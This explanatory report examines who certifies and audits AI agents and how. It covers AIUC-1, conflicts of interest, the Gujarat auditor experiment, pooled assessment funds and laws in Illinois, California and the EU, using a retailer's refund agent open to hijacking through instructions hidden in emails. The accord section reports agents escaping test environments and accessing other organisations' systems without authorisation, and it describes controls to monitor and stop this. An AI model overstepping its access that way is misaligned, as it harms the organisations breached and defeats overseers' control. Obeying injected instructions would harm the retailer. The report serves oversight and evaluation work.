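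The retailer can fix the flaws that the tests reveal before AIUC decides on the certificate. Those fixes are good for security, but a supplier who sees only the certificate won't know whether the agent resisted every attack at first or failed dozens and passed after repairs. The supplier should ask for the test report and the pass mark, because passing could require that no attacks succeed or only that fewer than an agreed number do.

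The auditor then sends its report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a customer-service agent, estimates that the process takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent goes through new technical tests at least every three months.

Even quarterly tests may miss some versions of the agent. Suppose the developer releases a new model at the start of the year and every two months after that, and the retailer switches to each one immediately. Tests at the start of the year and after three, six and nine months would cover four of the year's six models, missing the ones released after four and ten months.

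The standard partly covers this gap by requiring the retailer to run its own tests before major changes. In its response, AIUC also recommends a new, targeted assessment whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change in a way that could affect risk. A retailer that treats a new model as a routine software update would skip both the tests and the reassessment.

It is less clear what happens if the agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for a grace period or repairs. The retailer should settle this with its auditor beforehand, particularly if a contract requires it to stay certified.

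### AIUC's overlapping roles

AIUC does most of the important jobs in this process.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from a large group of security executives |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
| Auditing the controls | Outside firms such as Schellman |
| Running the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling insurance for the agent | AIUC |
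| Paying insurance claims | A licensed insurer that works with AIUC, according to Mindgard |

Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most serious weakness of AIUC-1. He compares it to banks paying the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008, and cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that every step involves a conflict of interest. The client also chooses its auditor, so auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, an older kind of assurance report.

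AIUC's main reply is that insurance creates the opposite incentive. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that AIUC said at its launch that safer agents would get better insurance terms, which "aligns incentives for builders, buyers and insurers". AIUC's founders add that losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance and said that, for this reason, its recommendations did not favour any particular certificate. It accepted that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could spread false confidence.

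The strength of the insurance argument depends on how much AIUC loses when a certified agent fails. Mindgard reports that AIUC designs and prices the policies and earns commission on them, while the partner insurer pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on how the policies perform as a group.

Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC earns $30,000 for each certificate and a $7,500 commission on each policy, plus another $2,500 per policy in any year without a very large claim. Certifying a weak agent and selling a policy for it would bring in $37,500 immediately. If AIUC has sold 100 policies, one very large claim would cost it $250,000 in lost bonuses. AIUC would then gain, on average, from certifying the weak agent if the chance of such a claim was below 37,500/250,000, or 15%.

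So the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than an insurer would have if it had to pay the claim itself. The example leaves out AIUC's reputation and the risk that its partner would end the arrangement, either of which could matter more than the bonuses. It also leaves out clients who never buy the insurance, and AIUC loses no commission when their agents fail.

ISO/IEC 17065 provides for some of AIUC's overlapping roles. It allows a certifier to develop its own requirements, and to both run tests and make certification decisions as long as different people do each. AIUC also accredits the outside auditors whose work it relies on, which is more unusual. Zeltser points out that the framework therefore rests on AIUC's own authority, whereas separate accreditation bodies oversee certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

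Advising and auditing may also be less strictly separated under AIUC-1. Sensiba offers clients "practical recommendations" during the process and works with them to close gaps before the tests. This may only mean explaining what the standard requires. But an auditor that proposed a particular fix for the refund tool and then approved it would be checking its own advice. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids that in audits of AI management systems, but doesn't apply to AIUC-1.

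### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 show about an agent

Many companies will show the retailer other documents instead of an AIUC-1 certificate, most likely an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Neither is a test of whether an attacker can hijack an agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a further audit every year.

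A certified developer should have people responsible for AI risks and a working procedure for dealing with them, so someone is more likely to investigate when a customer reports a hijacked agent. But as Sensiba points out, the certificate doesn't show whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba sells both kinds of audit, so it gains if clients decide they need both, though its description fits the scope of the standard.

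A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The AICPA, the main professional body for US accountants, created the system. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

A SOC 2 report might establish that only two named employees can change an agent's instructions, which would make tampering from inside harder. But an attacker who hides instructions in an email doesn't need an employee's password, because the agent reads the email with its own valid access. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 does not cover such risks, although KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI.

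| Question about the retailer's agent | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a working process for managing AI risks? | Yes, this is its main subject | Only partly | Partly |
| Can outsiders log in and change the agent's settings? | Not tested directly | Often covered | Covered, if in scope |
| Does the agent obey instructions hidden in an email? | Not tested | Not tested | Tested, if in scope |
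| How often do assessors return? | Every year | Depends on the company, often every year | At least every three months for technical tests |

These documents can complement one another. The AICPA and AIUC have announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. Desai calls the offering promising, but her firm was the first to audit against AIUC-1, so it stands to benefit. The combination would give the retailer evidence about ordinary access controls and attacks on the agent, but AIUC would keep all its overlapping roles.

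### Too few assessors

Few external organisations can assess AI agents. NPR's sources counted a few dozen organisations in AI assessment worldwide, and the market for certifying agents is smaller still. When Sensiba announced that it had joined the AIUC-1 auditors, it named five others: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Sensiba's accreditation was provisional because an audit of its competence was still under way. BSI also offers the part of the assessment that covers operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve at most five verification organisations, according to AI Frontiers.

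Counting firms also overstates their capacity, because a large accountancy firm may have thousands of auditors but only a handful who can attack an AI agent. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every member of an audit team needs to understand AI, but the members can divide the more specialised technical knowledge among themselves. The team as a whole must be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

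Giving testing, decisions and appeals to different people makes an assessor trustworthy, but it takes more AI specialists, who are scarce. Suppose an assessor has six. If three test the retailer's agent, one reviews the results and makes the decision, and one stays out of the case to hear a possible appeal, only one is left for other clients. If two of the six have advised the retailer in the past two years, only four can work on the case, too few to fill these five roles. A firm with 60 specialists could fill them easily, so strict rules on internal structure favour large firms.

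Insurance requirements also favour large certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have cover in proportion to their clients' revenue, so a five-person assessor might be able to afford cover for certifying the retailer but not a developer with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

Developers can also shrink the pool of independent assessors by buying testing companies. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to attack their own AI applications before real attackers do. The purchase may well improve OpenAI's testing, but any test that Promptfoo's staff run on OpenAI's models is now self-assessment, and they have a conflict of interest when they test a competitor's model. A retailer choosing between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model might reasonably want a second opinion on results from a tool that OpenAI owns.

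The prospect of being bought by a developer can affect an assessor's judgement. A founder who hopes to sell has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer owns no shares in the company and pays it no fees yet. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI, but other assessors may accept one. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, although a developer can still hire its staff one at a time.

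Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities, so that the number of auditors can grow quickly without a fall in quality. A new firm could then qualify to check the retailer's payment logs and access controls without having to prove it can red-team a leading AI model.

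## Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Someone has to choose the assessor, pay for the assessment, and set its scope. The retailer would normally do all three, but different parties can do them. A regulator could choose the assessor and make the retailer pay. METR pays for its own work at OpenAI, but OpenAI chose to admit it and agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the assessor | Who usually sets the scope | Main weakness |
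|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | The company | The company, by contract | Lenient assessors win repeat business |
| All companies, through a pooled fee | A fund administrator | The assessor, with an overseer's approval | Large payers may gain influence over the fund |
| Government | An agency, which may do the work itself | The law or the agency | Political pressure |
| Donors | The assessor offers, and the company accepts or refuses | The company and the assessor negotiate it | Donors' own interests, and no right of access |
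| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer, according to what the policy covers | Nobody tests for harm outside the policy |

Direct payment involves the largest sums so far. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their evaluation work. Insurers have better reasons to choose a strict assessor, but only for losses they would have to cover. If the retailer's policy covers fraudulent refunds but not leaked addresses, its insurer has little reason to pay for a test of whether the agent leaks them.

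Every possible payer has some interest in the result, so preventing the assessed company from choosing its assessor may matter more than finding a payer with no interest in the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator.

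The state already had rules against cheating. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

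The sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them got a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
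- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the colleges' measurements, 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

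Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report such a false pass. They still reported some, since 39% of their particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

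About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

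The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that this part helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Surprise checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit.

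3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, repeat checks and fixed fees in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015.

### What could carry over to agents

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the assessor measures, so both could work for agents. An administrator could choose the retailer's assessor by lot and pay a fee that covers a thorough test. But random assignment needs enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only two firms can red-team a leading model, the developer knows that either could be assigned and can stay on good terms with both.

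Repeat checks are harder to use for AI agents than for chimney emissions. An engineering college can sample the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but a red team's results depend on which attacks it thinks to try, and the retailer may have changed the agent since the first test.

Suppose the agent has a serious flaw that any competent team has a 60% chance of finding. An honest first team will miss it and a second team will find it 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). Suppose a lenient team reports only half the flaws it finds, and so reports this one 30% of the time. A second team will contradict it 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). In 20 such cases, the honest team can expect about five contradictions and the lenient one about eight, which is too small a difference to prove anything. In 100 cases, the expected numbers are 24 and 42, a difference that is hard to explain by luck. Operators like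 the retailer might supply 100 comparable cases, but a handful of leading developers would take years to do so.

Some parts of an assessment are easier to repeat. A second firm could replay the first firm's recorded attacks against a frozen copy of the agent, or compare a sample of refunds with the bank statement. These checks would show whether the first firm did the work it reported, but not whether its attacks were any good.

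Paying red teams for accuracy could even do harm. If two teams earned more when their results matched, both would do best to use the same well-known attacks, and a team that found an unusual flaw would look inaccurate. A better way to check a reported flaw is to have the second team try to reproduce it from the first team's instructions.

The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because in the year before the experiment, about 10% of those that filed audits had their utilities disconnected at least once. An honest report on the retailer's agent may change very little if nobody with power over the retailer acts on it.

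### Leniency when someone else assigns the work

In the earlier example, a certifier gained from leniency if the chance of exposure was below 16%, because a lenient report raised the chance of renewal from 50% to 90%. If a lottery decides who assesses the client next, the certifier has the same chance of being chosen again whether or not its report is lenient. Leniency then brings no gain, so even a small risk of exposure makes it unprofitable.

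The incentive to be lenient returns if the client keeps some influence over the choice of assessor. Suppose the client can object to an assessor, so a lenient report raises the assessor's chance of further work by five percentage points. The expected gain is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000. If the assessor would lose $5 million from exposure, leniency is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 2%.

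Other business with the client matters more. If the certifier also hopes for $8 million of consulting work, and a lenient report raises its chance of getting that work by 40 percentage points, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 64%, even if a fair lottery assigns the assessments. Kalkar and colleagues would bar assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

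A guaranteed flat fee instead tempts the assessor to do as little work as possible. Suppose the fee is $200,000, a thorough assessment costs $150,000 and a superficial one costs $50,000. Superficial work adds $100,000 to the assessor's profit. If the administrator rechecks 20% of assessments and always recognises superficial work, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to make superficial work less profitable on average than thorough work. Losing future assignments could be a large enough penalty, but only for an assessor that expects many of them.

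Random assignment might also reduce unconscious bias, since the assessor never had to persuade the client to hire them. The Gujarat results are weaker evidence for that, because auditors who invent readings just below a legal limit are presumably misreporting on purpose.

### A compulsory fund for AI assessments

Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed design for pooled payment in AI. A law would make companies pay an evaluation fee in advance, scaled to the expected workload and complexity. Leading developers would pay first, and companies that use AI, like the retailer, would contribute as the market grew to include them.

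A designation body would decide which assessors qualify, and a fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would be part of the designation body but governed separately, with no role for companies or assessors in its governance. A public body would approve the budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year.

Qualified firms would bid to assess the retailer's agent by submitting plans that state the question, the version of the agent, their methods and the evidence they need. The assessor would therefore propose the scope, and the designation body would check that the assessor's requests for information were proportionate. An allocation committee would reject inadequate bids before comparing prices. The retailer could object to the chosen firm because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification,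 but could not pick a replacement.

The administrator would pay the assessor at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection, and would not need to see the findings first. The assessor could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because a payment for each failure would be an incentive to report as many as possible.

Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat assessments, retests and responses to incidents. If someone hijacked the retailer's agent a month after a clean report, the reserve could pay for a second team, and neither the retailer nor the first assessor could veto the work. The rest would pay for ordinary assessments, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration.

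Assessors might try to please the allocation committee instead of the client. The committee might favour firms that rarely find anything if it fears embarrassment, or alarmist firms if it wants to look tough. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules for committee members, and allow either rotation or competition among qualified bidders. A lottery among those bidders, as in Gujarat, would leave the committee less room for favouritism. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in their design do not exist yet.

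### Where the design comes from

Kalkar and colleagues borrow different parts of the fund from older institutions, none of which does everything they propose.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US public companies, shows how a central body could collect the money to pay assessors. Companies and broker-dealers must pay the PCAOB a support fee or face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. But the fee pays for supervising the auditors, not for the audits. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is not evidence that it works to have a central body assign assessors.

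Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. A company can't take its application to a more lenient American agency, although it does provide its own clinical trial results. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, which gives the industry a regular chance to negotiate over how the agency works.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays, so it may pay for an assessor it did not choose. Kalkar and colleagues adapt this into a panel, funded from the protected reserve, that would give a second opinion on disputed findings.

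Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions about their content. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, which started with $130 million, so the company can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Trustees with fixed terms must also consent before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the trust relies on Meta to add money, and Meta could stop. If a developer set up a similar trust for its assessors, their funding would be secure for several years, but then they would depend on the developer's goodwill again.

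### METR and its donors

METR relies on donations instead of fees from developers. In 2024 it received about $17 million of the roughly $38 million that donors gave to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Protos converted this to an annual rate of $142 million, but donors may not keep giving at that rate.

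METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also gets some public money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Bak-Coleman object to METR's ties to people who invest in AI companies or work for them. Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a nonprofit between an investor and an assessor removes the investor's influence. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that under the rules for accountants, staff members' social ties to AI company employees would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

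METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses those that remain. It also argues that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic pays METR, but it doesn't settle whether a donor's investments matter.

Those investments can be very large. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife gave a nonprofit up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth more than $7 billion. A report that cut the value of such a holding by 1% would cost the nonprofit $70 million, about as much as METR raised in six months. It is not confirmed that any of this money reaches METR. But a donor with a stake that size would have a financial interest in the findings, even if they were mainly worried about AI risk and never mentioned the shares.

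A wider mix of donors would make METR less dependent on any one of them, but it would not give METR a right to enter a company or set the scope of an assessment there. The developer would still partly control both decisions. Donors also influence which subjects get attention. METR's new money will fund work on autonomous AI, monitoring and incidents, and few philanthropists are likely to pay for a test of one retailer's refund agent. That is one reason to take seriously Apollo Research's view that assessors should earn fair pay, at least until the field has developed further.

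### Capture, delay and political pressure

In August 2026, Sacks also attacked a proposal for an industry-wide body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which sides with him, quotes his prediction that the body would slow American companies, help China win and become "pure regulatory capture".

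A pooled fund doesn't have to approve releases. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to act on them. But if a law required developers to wait for an assessment before each release, a queue could form.

How long developers would wait depends mostly on the number of teams. Six developers each releasing a model every two months would need 36 assessments a year. At 20 business days each, that is 720 days of work for a full team, or about three teams working 240 days a year. Three teams would be enough only if the releases were evenly spaced. If all six developers released models in the same month, three would have to wait unless the fund paid for spare teams, which would have little to do in other months. A fund could pay for that idle time, which a single client would be unlikely to do.

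Capture is harder to prevent, because the obvious remedies conflict. A flat fee of $1 million would be trivial for a leading developer but could ruin a start-up with $2 million in revenue, so large companies might welcome it as a way to keep out competitors. A sliding scale protects the start-up but makes the fund depend on the few companies that pay the most. Those companies could lobby for lower fees or easier rules, or threaten to challenge the fund in court. A law that set the fee formula and required payment in advance would at least stop them from withholding money after a bad report.

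An assessor paid by the government is exposed to the government's influence instead of the company's. In June 2026, thezvi noted in *AI #172* that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. The pooled fund would face some of the same pressure if politicians could influence whoever approved its budget.

Mixed funding can limit the influence of any one payer. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee its research and review the results. A funder that disliked a finding could withdraw only its own contribution, though the institute would still be badly hurt by losing half its income.

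Retailers could start a small fund without waiting for a law. Kalkar and colleagues point to the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay sliding-scale fees for a joint factory safety programme. A retail association could collect fees in the same way, draw assessors by lot and set aside money for repeat tests. But a retailer that expected a bad result could refuse to join, so the fund would mainly assess companies that expected to do well.

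## What do laws and voluntary agreements require?

A retailer that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary fund, but it can't opt out of a law that covers it. So far, few companies are legally required to have outsiders assess their AI. Illinois is the only US state that will require leading AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California and Connecticut are creating official lists of independent verification organisations (IVOs), but companies don't have to use one. IVO is the term in US laws and bills for a designated or licensed assessor. The European Union lets most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves. In a few cases, the assessment must be done by a notified body, which is an assessor that a national authority has designated.

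| Instrument | Status | Who needs an assessment | How often | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Every year | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, procedures due by 2028 | Nobody | – | IVOs that the state designates |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, pilot scheme | Volunteers | – | Up to five IVOs that the state approves |
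| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Every six months | IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Every six months | IVOs that CAISI licenses |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | The companies that signed | Not specified | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
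| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, phased in | Providers | Before sale and after a substantial change | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | Signatories with the most advanced models | For most new models | Qualified independent evaluators |

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires an outside audit for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California and New York already had similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, but Illinois went further by adding the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

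Under the Act, an auditor is independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and no payment depends on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. If the term covers only investments, an auditor that gets 30% of its revenue from the developer would still qualify as independent. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, but the audit rule sets no cooling-off period.

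Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, but they don't need a licence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will combine AI expertise, audit experience and the required independence.

The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, which no embedded evaluator has. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, so the officials who might act on a bad report first see it with the developer's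 redactions.

The audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and does not test security. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. If a developer promised in its framework to run 300 attacks on every new agent, the auditor could confirm that it had run all 300, even if they were old attacks that no longer worked. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could reveal, for instance, that nobody in charge of safety has the authority to delay a release.

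Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $3 million is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company the audit rule covers, so a published finding that the company broke its own safety rules might well cost it more than the fine.

### California, Connecticut and Virginia

Ramos reports that California's governor signed two bills about assessors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application procedures for IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is controlled by the company it assesses or depends on it for operations or management.

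The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the rules. The engineers know what is practical, but their employers may later hire the IVOs created under those rules.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO. An IVO must report each year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance, but it does not have to publish what it found at a particular company. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

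The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The bill's digest on CalMatters describes a registry "allowing" auditors to register, but Kalkar and colleagues describe registration as a requirement. Either way, the retailer can learn from the registry who offers audits, but much less about whether those auditors are any good.

California's and Illinois's schemes aren't yet linked. Illinois will create demand for auditors without an official list of qualified ones. California will create such a list, but nothing guarantees that developers will hire from it. A developer could use a California IVO for its Illinois audit, though Illinois doesn't require that.

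Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, gives companies more reason to volunteer for assessment. Its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's standards for risk and harm. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the verification as evidence in its favour in civil cases. Virginia's HB 797 only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful there. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose the risks it assesses.

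### Bills in Congress

Neither federal proposal was law when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed them in October 2026. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to show an IVO every six months that they are reducing catastrophic risks. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is at an even earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June. It also provides for assessments twice a year and would override some state laws on AI. Depending on the final wording, those could include Illinois's audit requirement, which would then be canceled before any audits start.

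Developers usually release a model every two months, which means about three releases between these assessments and about six between Illinois's yearly audits.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade small assessors to take on developers whose mistakes could cost billions, but it would also reduce what assessors lose by being careless. In the earlier example, a certifier that would lose $5 million if exposed gained from leniency when the chance of exposure was below 16%. If $3 million of that loss were damages that nobody could now recover, because they couldn't prove the certifier acted on purpose, the threshold would rise to 40% (the $0.8 million gain divided by the remaining $2 million loss).

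### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord followed several incidents in which agents got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

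The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside assessor that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the third layer as stating that companies will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This gives companies considerable choice over what is checked, because they need only one of the two, and auditors and evaluators tend to check different things. The company also decides what its controls are intended to do, and the assessor checks whether they work "as intended".

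Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of assessors' work, all of which would favour established firms like hers. But the accord's wording clearly does leave the gap she describes. Under it, Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could assess Anthropic as easily as METR could.

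The four layers also include no timetable or duty to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

The accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is more positive about self-regulation, but it too describes the accord as leaving questions open. Existing law may give the accord some force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised an independent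 audit it never had would be taking a legal risk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. For nearly all high-risk uses, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, draws up the documents and declares that the system conforms. ISO/IEC calls this first-party assessment.

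Providers must involve a notified body in two main situations. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess itself if relevant official standards exist and it has fully applied them. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. When AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the rules for that product apply, and they often require an outside assessor.

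The rules on a notified body's independence are stricter than those in Illinois. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The rule on competitors covers a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Neither the body nor its assessment staff may help design the systems it assesses or sell consulting that conflicts with its judgement. The body can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough, and can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. But the provider normally chooses its notified body, and the body keeps most of what it learns confidential.

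The original Act applied the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the amended text for the current dates. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

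General-purpose models, such as the one behind the retailer's agent, have been subject to separate rules since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced ones must test them, including with simulated attacks, but the Act lets developers run the tests themselves. NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended but not required.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes further than the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, with two main exceptions. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators are so scarce that the second exception could apply quite often.

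### Which rules would reach the retailer's agent?

None of these laws or agreements would require anyone outside the company to test the refund agent. Illinois's audit rule doesn't apply to the retailer because it hasn't trained a frontier model. An audit of the developer whose model runs the agent would concern catastrophic risk, which the Illinois Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes theft by an unsupervised model, but at $100 per refund, the agent would have to issue more than ten million refunds to exceed the damage threshold.

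The accord covers the developer if the developer signed it, but it does not cover the refund tool. EU law does not list customer service as a high-risk use, so the retailer's main duty there would be to tell shoppers they are dealing with an AI. If the retailer used the same model to screen job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply, but the provider could still do its own assessment of the system.

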